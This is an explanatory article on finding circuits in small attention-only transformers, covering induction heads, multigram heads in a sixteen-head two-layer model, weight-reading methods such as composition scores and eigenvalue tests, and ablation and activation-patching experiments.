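# Finding circuits in small transformers: induction heads, n-gram circuits and the methods that locate them

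## What a small transformer computes and what a circuit in it is

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, which may number from a few million to many billions, to improve its predictions on a large body of text. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained weights carry out, so the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work it out from the weights and the numbers the model computes while making a prediction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the foundations of the field's modern form partly to "Circuits", a research programme that Chris Olah and colleagues set out in 2020. The programme treated a network as composed of interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms.

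A circuit is a set of model components, together with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. In the smallest transformers, the components are attention heads, and the best-understood computation raises the probability of token B after token A if B followed A earlier in the text.

### Tokens, loss and the residual stream

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while it splits rare words into several tokens. For example, the sentence "Captain Morvath sailed at dawn, and the crew cheered Morvath" has thirteen tokens if every ordinary word and the comma is one token and the invented name splits into "Mor" and "vath". "Mor" is then at positions 2 and 12, and "vath" is at positions 3 and 13.

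At every position the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and training compares that output with the token that actually comes next. The penalty at position $k$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Averaged over the $K-1$ predictions in a text of $K$ tokens, and over $n$ texts, this is the next-token loss:

$$\ell_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n(K-1)}\sum_{i \le n}\;\sum_{k < K} \log p_w\!\left(t^i_{k+1}\mid t^i_1,\dots,t^i_k\right)$$

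Here $w$ stands for the weights and $t^i_k$ for the $k$-th token of text $i$. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 5,000 would have a loss of about 8.5 nats. A probability of 0.02 on the right token gives a loss of 3.9 nats, and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.5 nats. Most methods for finding circuits measure their effects in nats of loss.

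Between input and output, each position has its own running vector, the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector that the model stores for that entry of the vocabulary. Every attention head reads the vectors at the current and earlier positions, computes an update, and adds the update to the vector at the current position. Nothing overwrites the stream. In a model with two layers of heads and no other parts, the final vector at position $i$ is therefore a sum:

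$$x_i^{\text{final}} = e(t_i) + \sum_{h \in \text{layer }0} o_i^{h} + \sum_{h \in \text{layer }1} o_i^{h}$$

where $e(t_i)$ is the embedding and $o_i^h$ the output of head $h$. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, an observer can split any score into a share from the embedding and a share from each head. A rescaling step called layer normalization complicates the bookkeeping a little but leaves the picture intact.

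### One attention head

An attention head moves information from one position to another. It has four weight matrices: $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. From the residual stream $x_i$ at the current position it computes a query $W_Q x_i$, and from each position $j$ up to and including the current one it computes a key $W_K x_j$ and a value $W_V x_j$. These vectors are short; in the model described below they have 32 entries, against 256 in the residual stream. The match between query and key gives a score, and a softmax over the scores gives the attention weights:

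$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{32}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(s_{im})}$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one for each $i$. Positions after $i$ get no weight at all, since the model must predict them. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, which $W_O$ carries back to the width of the residual stream:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

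The four matrices act only in pairs. The score depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ through the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, since $s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j/\sqrt{32}$. The content that the head writes depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$ through $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis of small attention-only models on this split. $W_{QK}$ determines where a head attends, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from there. Each product is a 256-by-256 matrix, but its rank is at most 32 because it passes through a 32-dimensional bottleneck. A head can therefore read from and write to only small subspaces of the residual stream, and whether two heads interact depends on whether one reads from the subspace the other writes to.

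The QK and OV parts of an attention head have separate weights, so knowing what one does is not enough to determine what the other does. Two heads may both attend to the preceding token, but one may copy that token's identity forward while the other writes something that lowers the probability of a repetition. A plot of their attention weights would not show this difference because it reflects only the QK part.

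Some heads must attend by position rather than content. To allow this, the model below adds a learned vector for each position when it computes queries and keys, but not when it computes values. A head in the first layer can therefore attend to the previous position, but it copies only the token's identity from there.

### Bigrams, n-grams and induction patterns

The simplest regularity in text is between adjacent tokens. A bigram is a pair of consecutive tokens, and a model that predicts by bigrams needs only the current token to predict the next one. It doesn't need attention, because the embedding and unembedding together can store which tokens tend to follow each token.

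An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, such as the phrase "Chamber of Commerce" or, where the vocabulary is small, the pieces of a single word like "transactions". A skip n-gram allows gaps between tokens, as in "Prevent … from", "neither … nor", or an opening bracket and its closing partner. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) calls both kinds multigrams and mostly studies those with three or four tokens. A single head can handle a three-token skip n-gram by attending from the second token to the first and adding what the pair implies about the third, the token to be predicted.

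All of these are facts about the language as a whole, so a model can store them in its weights during training. "Chamber of", for example, makes "Commerce" likely in any text. An induction pattern is specific to one text. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a sequence $uv\,U\,uv$, where $u$ and $v$ are single tokens, $U$ is a stretch of any length, and $v$ follows $u$ in at most 5 per cent of cases in general ($q(v \mid u) \le 0.05$). The second "Morvath" in the example fits this definition because few words starting with "Mor" continue with "vath".

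The threshold excludes pairs where $v$ usually follows $u$. The model can predict the second occurrence of such a pair from bigram statistics, so a correct prediction doesn't show that it used the first. Wang and colleagues use a looser definition, which has no frequency condition and also admits longer repeated runs. This difference is easy to overlook, but it matters when comparing how much "induction" the two papers attribute to a head.

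### The induction circuit, step by step

At position 12 of the example, the model has just read the second "Mor" and must predict what comes next. The bigram route helps little because the name is invented. Two heads in successive layers can supply the answer through the following mechanism, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes.

The computation starts in layer 0 at position 3, which holds the first "vath". A previous-token head there attends to position 2, which holds "Mor", and its OV matrix, $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$, adds a transformed copy of the embedding of "Mor" to the residual stream at position 3. That stream now contains both the embedding of "vath" and a mark that amounts to "the token before this one was Mor". The head does the same at every position, so position 2 receives a mark for "Captain", position 4 ("sailed") a mark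 for "vath", and position 12 a mark for "cheered".

In layer 1 the induction head takes over, at position 12. Its query comes from the current token, "Mor". Its keys come from the marks, not from the tokens that stand at the earlier positions. The score between positions 12 and 3 is then approximately

$$s_{12,3} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{32}}\; e(\text{Mor})^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\; e(\text{Mor})$$

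If training has shaped the product $W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ to give a high value when the tokens on both sides match and a low value otherwise, position 3 gets the largest attention weight. Position 2 does not, even though it holds "Mor" itself, because its mark is "Captain". The head's OV matrix then copies the identity of "vath", which is also stored at position 3, into the stream at position 12, and the unembedding turns this into a higher score for "vath".

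At the next position, the same steps raise the probability of "sailed". This lets induction heads repeat whole passages, but it also causes errors when the sentence continues differently.

The formula contains no entry for the pair "Mor" and "vath". The weights have to store a test for sameness and an operation for copying, and both work for any two tokens. Olsson and colleagues stress that this differs from a fixed table of n-gram statistics. For that reason they identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English can't help. Real heads fall short of the ideal because they put an attention weight of less than one on the right position. The measurements form a continuum, with a clear group of heads near the top. Olsson and colleagues also argue that in small attention-only models these heads account for most of in-context learning,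 by which they mean that tokens late in a text are easier to predict than tokens near its start.

This takes two layers because the mark must be written before a head can search for it. In a one-layer model, every head reads the stream before any head has written to it, so the key at position 3 can depend only on the token "vath" and its position. A head could attend from "Mor" to "vath" if training had stored that particular pair, but this memorised association would not help with a name that never appeared in the training data. A head could also find the earlier "Mor" by matching identical tokens, but at position 2 there is only "Mor" to copy. Attending a fixed number of places back would work if repetitions always came at the same distance, but they do not. Adding more heads to the same layer does not help, because none of them can read the others' output.

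Evidence from training supports this. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed a two-layer model through 50,000 training steps. By about step 900, its predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best that bigram statistics allow. Its predictions of common three- and four-token n-grams then improved sharply until step 6,500. Next, previous-token attention rose in the two heads that later became part of the induction circuit, and the induction heads themselves appeared between steps 8,500 and 17,000. A one-layer model trained for comparison also reached its best bigram score at step 900 and then improved on n-grams, but it did not develop induction heads.

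### A model with sixteen heads

That two-layer model is now a common test case. Wang and colleagues analysed the same training run head by head, and Baker and colleagues used it to test their own method. The model has 3,355,016 parameters, two layers of eight heads, and a residual stream 256 numbers wide, and it reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. It has no feed-forward blocks, the parts of an ordinary transformer that process each position separately between the attention layers. Hoogland and colleagues left them out to compare their results with those of Elhage and Olsson. They trained the model on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text that includes program code and legal documents.

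The vocabulary is a version of GPT-2's, cut from 50,000 tokens to 5,000 to keep the model small. With fewer tokens, more words are split into pieces, so part of what looks like knowledge of phrases in this model is knowledge of how words are spelled. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the smaller vocabulary also made the bigram stage more prominent, because each bigram is more frequent.

The two attention layers hold less than 16 per cent of the model's parameters, and nearly all the rest are in the embedding and unembedding. The one-layer version has 3,091,336 parameters, 263,680 fewer than the two-layer model, and this difference is the size of one attention layer. Each head has about 33,000 weights.

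Researchers refer to a head by its layer and its number, counting both from zero, so head 1:6 is the seventh head of the second layer. Wang and colleagues labeled every head, mainly by the kind of text on which the model's predictions got worse when they removed that head's contribution.

| Heads | Label | Text for which they matter most |
|---|---|---|
| 0:1 | Previous-token | Proper nouns |
| 0:4 | Previous-token | Dates, runs of spaces |
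| 0:5 | Current-token | Unclear; it attends almost entirely to the current token |
| 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6 | Multigram | n-grams, among them prepositional phrases (0:0) |
| 0:7 | Multigram | Brackets, including nested ones |
| 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 | Multigram | n-grams and skip n-grams: numbers and "years ago" (1:0), news phrases (1:4) |
| 1:3, 1:5 | Multigram | Paired expressions such as "neither … nor" (1:3), brackets and quotation marks (1:5) |
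| 1:6 | Induction | Repetitions with punctuation and special characters, as in code |
| 1:7 | Induction | Repetitions in general |

The labels are based on different criteria. "Previous-token" and "current-token" describe where a head attends, while "induction" describes an algorithm. "Multigram" covers all the remaining heads, though removing them does mostly harm the prediction of n-grams and skip n-grams.

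The same roles recur across training runs, but the numbers of the heads that fill them vary. Wang and colleagues trained three more copies from different random starting points. In one of them the only induction head was 1:0, and in another there were two, 1:1 and 1:3. Every copy had at least one previous-token head, at least one induction head and a single current-token head, and the remaining heads seemed to be multigram heads.

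With only sixteen heads, a researcher can examine all 64 pairings of a layer-0 head with a layer-1 head and, given more time, all 65,536 subsets of heads. Retraining is also fast. One run took about six hours on a single A100 graphics processor, and Hoogland and colleagues saved 5,000 snapshots during it. Without feed-forward blocks, a layer-1 head receives information from the rest of the model only through the embeddings and the eight layer-0 heads, so a complete account of its inputs is feasible. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for large ones. However, a method may succeed on sixteen heads for reasons that have little to do with how well it works on other models.

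### What would show that a set of heads is a circuit

Which heads belong to the induction circuit, the best-known circuit in this small and well-studied model, is not quite settled. Baker and colleagues, citing Wang and colleagues, list five heads: the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7, the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4, and the current-token head 0:5. But Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as previous-token heads feeding induction heads, and write that they do not yet fully understand what 0:5 does. The connection they report for 0:5 is with the multigram heads of layer 1, whose weights came to read much more strongly from its output late in the formation of the induction heads, and then much less. The step-by-step mechanism above does not require a current-token head. Whether 0:5 belongs to the circuit depends on what counts as evidence of membership, which differs between methods.

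Researchers who read weights and attention patterns accept a set of heads as a circuit when the later heads' matrices read what the earlier heads write and each head attends where the proposed algorithm requires. Those who intervene on activations require that removing a head's output, or replacing it with the output from another text, damages the behaviour in the way the proposed mechanism predicts. Others use probing classifiers, small models trained to predict a property from activations, to check whether the information the computation needs (the identity of the preceding token, say) can be recovered at the position where the computation needs it. Baker and colleagues estimate how each head's expected behaviour would change if the training data shifted slightly towards one kind of text or another, and treat heads that respond alike as parts of one structure.

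## Reading circuits from weights and attention patterns

A trained transformer's weights determine everything it computes, and anyone who has them can multiply them together and study the result. A conclusion that follows from the weights alone holds for every text the model could receive, while an experiment covers only the texts tested. This is the main argument for considering a circuit found once someone can read its algorithm off the model. Elhage and colleagues compare this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Olsson and colleagues add that someone who trusts such an analysis can know how an induction head behaves without running it.

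The weights can also be used to predict a model's mistakes. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head in a one-layer model that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep". Its OV matrix receives only "keep", not the current word, so it raises "mind" and "bay" together. The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models. These errors would be hard to explain from the model's output alone.

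### Expanding a model into paths

A two-layer model is harder to read because its second layer works on a mixture of everything the first layer has added. To separate the mixture, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice. The first run records every attention weight $A_{ij}$, and the second uses the recorded weights instead of computing new ones. Apart from layer normalization, the second run consists only of matrix multiplications and additions, so the layers multiply out in the way that $(1+a)(1+b)$ becomes $1+a+b+ab$. The vector of vocabulary scores at position $i$ is then

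$$z_i = W_U\,e(t_i) \;+\; \sum_{h}\sum_{j} A^h_{ij}\,W_U W^h_{OV}\,e(t_j) \;+\; \sum_{g,h}\sum_{j} (A^h A^g)_{ij}\,W_U W^h_{OV} W^g_{OV}\,e(t_j)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding, the first sum runs over all heads, and the last sum pairs every layer-0 head $g$ with every layer-1 head $h$. Each term follows one path from the input tokens to the output. A model with two layers of eight heads has 1 + 16 + 64 = 81 such paths.

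The direct path, $W_U\,e(t_i)$, models bigrams. It often seems to store pairs that general grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Barack" and "Obama". In the last sum, a layer-1 head moves information that a layer-0 head has already moved. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair of heads a virtual attention head, because it has its own attention pattern, $A^hA^g$, and its own OV matrix. Two heads that each attend to the previous token can together move information two positions. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, virtual heads reduced the loss only slightly.

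This expansion takes the attention weights as given, so they need an explanation of their own. A layer-1 head computes its scores from residual streams to which the layer-0 heads have already written, and the same trick applies:

$$\sqrt{32}\;s^h_{ij} = e(t_i)^{\top}W^h_{QK}\,e(t_j) \;+\; \sum_{g}\sum_{m \le j} A^g_{jm}\;e(t_i)^{\top}W^h_{QK}W^g_{OV}\,e(t_m) \;+\;\dots$$

The remaining terms have a layer-0 head on the query side, or one on each side. Each side can come from the embedding or any of the eight heads, so every layer-1 head has 9 × 9 = 81 terms. The term that lets an induction head find "vath" after the second "Mor" is in the double sum, with the previous-token head as $g$ and $m = j-1$.

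In these interactions, the earlier head alters the later head's keys (K-composition), queries (Q-composition) or values (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it moves and so produces the virtual heads.

### Composition scores

With 64 pairs of heads and three ways for each pair to interact, a researcher needs a quick way to see which interactions are large. Elhage and colleagues use a ratio of matrix norms. For K-composition it is

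$$C_K(g,h) = \frac{\lVert W^h_{QK}\,W^g_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W^h_{QK}\rVert_F\;\lVert W^g_{OV}\rVert_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The version for Q-composition transposes $W^h_{QK}$, and the version for V-composition puts $W^h_{OV}$ in its place. The ratio is zero when the later head reads nothing from the subspace the earlier one writes to.

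Composition scores are small even for heads that compose strongly. In a residual stream 256 numbers wide, two unrelated matrices score about $1/\sqrt{256} \approx 0.06$ by chance. Two heads that share all 32 of their directions, each equally strong, score only $1/\sqrt{32} \approx 0.18$. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the score expected for random matrices of the same shape. Most heads in their model composed less than random matrices would.

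Their plot of these scores, as first published, was wrong. It showed only K-composition between one layer-0 head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and several layer-1 heads, which turned out to be induction heads. This had looked like strong support for reading weights, since a general search over all pairs had found the circuit. Chris Olah explains in a correction added to the paper that their software had reordered the matrices in each product, which leaves eigenvalues unchanged but alters the Frobenius norm. The software had accidentally measured how much a layer-1 head builds its queries from the subspace that a layer-0 head writes to. An induction head should do this with the output of a previous-token head, so the faulty measure responded strongly to induction and filtered out other interactions.

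The corrected plot still supports the circuit, since the link between the previous-token head and the induction heads is as important as before. Two of the induction heads also rely on a layer-0 head that attends to the last several tokens. The search that found the circuit was less general than it had seemed.

### The eigenvalue test for copying

A composition score shows that one head reads from another, but not what the reading head does with the information. An induction head must both match and copy. Copying depends on the matrix $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$, where $W_E$ holds the embeddings of all tokens. Each column of $M$ lists how attention to one token changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $M$ has 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect.

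Elhage and colleagues use eigenvalues to summarise the matrix $M$, which maps attended tokens to changes in output scores. If $Mv = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ is positive, attention to the combination of tokens $v$ raises the scores of that same combination. A random matrix has positive and negative eigenvalues in equal proportion, while a copying matrix should have mostly positive ones. The sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values measures this balance on a scale from −1 to 1. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant degree, which agreed with the researchers' inspection of the expanded weights.

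The same test works for matching, using the matrix $W_E^{\top} W^{h}_{QK} W^{g}_{OV} W_E$ with the previous-token head as $g$. Positive eigenvalues mean that attention rises when the token before the attended position is the same as the current one. All the induction heads in the two-layer model scored near the positive extreme on both copying and matching. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads for their large K-composition, so they ask whether the result was circular. They answer that a large product need not have positive eigenvalues. This holds despite the software error, because a norm does not depend on sign, so the heads could have failed the test.

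Positive eigenvalues do not guarantee that every token raises its own score. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough for a counterexample:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

A matrix over two tokens can have eigenvalues 1 and 2 even though attention to the first token lowers that token's own score by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Elhage and colleagues know of such cases and treat the eigenvalue statistic as strong evidence of copying "on average", not as proof.

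### Scores from repeated random tokens

Products of weights become much harder to interpret once a model has feed-forward blocks. Olsson and colleagues also wanted to study large models, so they scored every head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, averaging over ten examples. The prefix-matching score is the average attention from a token to the position just after its earlier occurrence. The copying score measures how much the head's output raises the score of the token it attends to. An induction head must score high on both measures. To find the earlier-layer head that works with an induction head, they used a previous-token score, the average attention to the position just before the current one.

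To see how the prefix-matching score works, take a block of $K$ different random tokens and repeat it once, so that positions $K+1$ to $2K$ hold the same tokens as positions 1 to $K$. The current token at position $K+i$ also stands at position $i$, so the hit is at position $i+1$:

$$\text{prefix matching} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} A_{K+i,\;i+1}$$

With $K = 50$, the token at position 63 first appeared at position 13, so only attention to position 14 counts. For the last token, at position 100, the position that counts is 51, where the second copy begins. A head that always puts 0.8 of its attention on the position that counts scores 0.8, whatever the block length. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each visible position $1/(K+i)$, so it scores about $0.69/K$, or 0.014 for this block. A head that attends only to the earlier occurrence itself, such as position 13 for the token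 at position 63, scores zero.

The average score doesn't distinguish a head that puts 0.8 on the hit for half of the tokens and nothing for the rest from one that always puts 0.4 there, since both score 0.4. The fixed block length is a more serious weakness because the hit is always 49 places back. A head that always attended 49 places back would score 1 without matching any tokens. Varying the block length or inspecting the weights rules this out. Olsson and colleagues found that, in small attention-only models, the prefix-matching score correlates well with the eigenvalues of the matching matrix, and the copying score with those of the copying matrix.

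### The abrupt change during training

Because such scores take little compute, Olsson and colleagues could follow heads through training in 34 models. Twelve were small models with one to six layers, some without feed-forward blocks, and the team saved 200 snapshots of each. Six larger models had 4 to 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters, with 14 or 15 snapshots each. The rest were small models trained only on books and models with a modified architecture.

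In every model with more than one layer, the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In-context learning improved in the same window. Olsson and colleagues measure it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, and this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there. The loss curve had a visible bump. None of this happened in standard one-layer models.

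Predictions for single tokens changed as one would expect if induction heads had formed. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

The timing doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. The evidence is also coarser for the large models, because their snapshots came at steps that doubled each time, so only about one falls within the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The change is also abrupt only in a relative sense, since the induction heads in the sixteen-head model that Hoogland and colleagues trained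 took about a sixth of the run to form.

Changing the architecture gave firmer evidence, though Olsson and colleagues consider their ablations the strongest. An induction head needs an earlier layer only to get the preceding token into its keys, so they let each head mix the key at position $j$ with the key at position $j-1$, in a learned proportion. With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning they had lacked, and two-layer models developed it earlier. This supports the proposed mechanism because the result could be predicted from the mechanism in advance. It shows what is sufficient in a small model, but larger models may also have other mechanisms.

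### Head scores and weights in models trained only to retrieve

Models predict natural text using both retrieval from the context and memorised facts. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, designed a task with nothing to memorise. Each example is a series of random vectors followed by a query vector that correlates with just one of them, at a random position. The model must predict the vector that followed that one, up to a fixed transformation and some noise.

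The loss stayed flat at first, then dropped sharply and flattened again. During the first plateau, the previous-token and induction scores were close to what random attention would give. They rose to nearly 1 exactly when the loss dropped, and they stayed there. In the basic two-layer model, layer 0 became the previous-token layer and layer 1 the induction layer. Gonon and colleagues repeated the experiment using the GPT-2 and Llama 3 designs, with 2 to 32 layers and contexts of up to 1,024 vectors. Poor training settings delayed or prevented the drop, but every model that solved the task had high scores. The team also froze the attention blocks of one trained model and retrained only its input and output embeddings on images of handwritten characters. The model adapted quickly, which suggests that the heads had learned a general way of matching.

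The agreement in timing is more convincing here than in language models, because training has little else to improve. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how much of the drop in a language model's loss comes from induction heads.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer attention-only transformer, with one head per layer, on lists of items and labels. Each list ended with an item from earlier in the list, and the model had to give its label. They rewrote the products of the model's weight matrices as grids with a row and a column for every token and position. Each layer's grid had one dominant line in a single block, with some noise around it. The first layer's line made each position attend to the one before it. The second layer's line matched the current token with the token the first layer had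 retrieved. In the output matrix, the line passed on the token the second layer had retrieved. Together, these steps form the induction algorithm, and the grids cover any input sequence the model could receive.

Muşat and colleagues study a simplified version of the model with $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of the input vectors. They prove that training can change these weights along only 19 directions, however large $D$ is. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, each training step uses the whole data distribution, and rotating the data vectors does not change that distribution. When they trained the model, the weights grew large along only three of the 19 directions. One makes each label attend to its item, another makes the final item attend to the right label, and the third outputs that label. When they let the weights change only along these three directions, the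 loss fell in almost the same way, but slightly sooner.

Treating a circuit as an algorithm read from the weights works very well for a model this small, because the algorithm leaves almost nothing unexplained. But the simplified model makes this easier by storing each layer's output in a separate part of the residual stream instead of adding it to what is already there. Language models don't separate layer outputs this way, and their heads also perform many other functions.

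### What scores and weight products can miss

A score detects only the pattern it was designed to detect. Prefix matching is useful for finding heads 1:6 and 1:7 in the sixteen-head model, but it doesn't detect the many heads there that track n-gram statistics. A high score also doesn't identify the mechanism that produced it. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different induction circuit. An earlier head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and a later head uses Q-composition to shift that position forward by one and attend there. This circuit can produce the same prefix-matching score as the usual one without a previous-token head.

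Any threshold on the scores is also somewhat arbitrary. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues describe a head that copies text literally, with a prefix-matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89. Another head, which helps with translation, scores 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Olsson and colleagues count both as induction heads, though a strict cut-off for copying would exclude the translation head. They guess that later layers process that head's output further.

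One argument for reading weights is that composition scores cover every pair of heads, so researchers don't have to choose a pattern to look for in advance. The corrected plot by Elhage and colleagues partly supports this, because it shows a connection that the simplest account of induction doesn't include. Researchers still need a hypothesis to work out what each connection does.

Attention patterns have a different weakness, because a head may attend to a token without using its content. When an induction head finds no match, it usually attends to the first token of the text, where the value vector is small. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector. If a head gives 0.7 of its attention to a value of length 0.1 and 0.3 to one of length 2, the products are 0.07 and 0.6, so the second value contributes more despite receiving less attention.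 The length shows how much the head moves but not what effect it has. For a layer-1 head in a two-layer attention-only model, the OV matrix shows the effect, because the head's output goes straight to the unembedding. A layer-0 head can also act through later heads, as the previous-token head does in induction, and its attention pattern alone doesn't reveal that role.

The softmax makes it hard to determine attention from the weights alone. Products of matrices give attention scores, but a head's attention to one position also depends on the scores of all the others. If a match scores 5 and every other position scores 0, the match gets 0.75 of the attention among 50 positions. Among 1,024 positions, the sixteen-head model's maximum context length, it gets only 0.13. The same weights can therefore produce a strong induction head in a short text and a weak one in a long text. Large entries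 in a QK matrix also aren't comparable from one query to another, because adding a constant to all the scores for one query doesn't change its attention.

Recording the attention weights from a real run avoids this difficulty for the output, because the path expansion then includes the softmax's results. The prefix-matching score also avoids it, because it uses attention after the softmax. But both methods depend on particular texts, so they are less general than reading the model's weights.

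In a comment published with the study by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports a test of how closely heads in small two-layer models follow the algorithm. He replaced a head's attention with an idealised version and compared the loss with the loss after removing the head. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, a rule that attends to the first token and to exact matches of the current token recovered about 65 per cent. Matching the last two tokens as well raised this to about 75 per cent, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

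## Testing circuits by ablation and activation patching

Adam Scherlis changed a model while it ran and measured the effect on the loss. Researchers who rely on interventions argue that only interventions can show what a component does. The weights determine how a head would respond to any text, but the size of a matrix product doesn't show how much a path matters for the texts the model actually handles. Attention scores, and when they rise during training, don't show this either.

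An intervention avoids these problems because a researcher can repeat a run with the same weights and text, changing only one head's output. Any change in the prediction must then come from that head. Olsson and colleagues compare removing a head to a knockout experiment in genetics, though a biologist can't keep the rest of an organism as constant. The result still depends on what the researcher substitutes for the head's output.

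### Removing a head

Ablation replaces a head's output $o_i^h$ at every position and compares the loss before and after. The replacement can be zero, the head's average output over many texts, or its output on some other text $x'$:

$$\text{zero: } o_i^h \to 0 \qquad\quad \text{mean: } o_i^h \to \bar{o}^h \qquad\quad \text{resample: } o_i^h \to o_i^h(x')$$

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of "the" at every position, and the other weights have adapted to this during training. The head carries no information about the text, yet zero ablation raises the loss because the model now gives "the" too low a probability everywhere. Mean ablation keeps the constant, so the loss doesn't change. But a head's average output can be a vector that it doesn't produce on any text. If a head copies "vath" in one text and "sailed" in another, its average output is a mixture of the two, which later heads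 never received as input during training.

Resample ablation uses only outputs that the head really produces. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer it because more interpretability projects have used it. They also cite Lawrence Chan and colleagues' (2022) argument that zeros and averages take a model too far from activations that can actually occur. However, an induction head's output from another text will promote a name from that text, so the loss includes the harm from a wrong suggestion as well as from the absence of the right one.

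Olsson and colleagues zero-ablated heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all, and ran the model on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens for each ablation. In small attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads, from the start of the abrupt change until the end of training. Removing an induction head also tended to reverse the changes in the model's predictions that had occurred during that abrupt change. The researchers did not ablate heads in their large models, where the computation required grows faster than the number of parameters, and they consider the result only suggestive for small models with feed-forward blocks.

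Their main results come from a version of ablation that preserves attention patterns. It removes a head's contribution to the outputs of later heads but keeps those heads attending to the same positions as before. This isolates what an induction head itself adds to the prediction. It can't measure a previous-token head's role in the induction circuit, because that head affects where the induction head attends.

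Removing most of the other heads seemed to increase in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues attribute this to how they measure in-context learning, which is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. If those losses are 3.0 and 2.6 nats, the measure is 0.4. Removing an n-gram head might raise the loss at the 50th token by 0.3 but the loss at the 500th by only 0.2, because late in a text the model can often predict the same token by repeating earlier text. The measure then rises to 0.5, although the model predicts worse at both positions.

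### Patching one run into another

Activation patching is a narrower test than ablation. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect and tests which component carries that difference to the output. For induction, the clean prompt can be "Captain Morvath sailed at dawn, and the crew cheered Mor", which the model should continue with "vath". The corrupted prompt begins with "Captain Delvath" and is otherwise the same. Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so their positions line up, but "Mor" has no earlier occurrence to match in the corrupted prompt.

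The measure is the logit of "vath" minus the logit of some other ending, such as "rick". The procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every head's output. The logit difference is, say, 4.0.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt. The difference is 0.5, slightly above zero because "vath" still occurs in the text and some heads promote any recent token.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but give the previous-token head its saved clean output at position 3. The model recomputes everything that depends on it, and the difference comes to 3.2.

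The share of the clean behaviour that this one output restores is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{3.2 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} \approx 77\%$$

A researcher repeats the third run for every head, and for every position if position matters. The recoveries need not add up to 100 per cent, because some heads, such as the previous-token head and the induction head, lie on the same path. Patching the induction head alone might restore 90 per cent.

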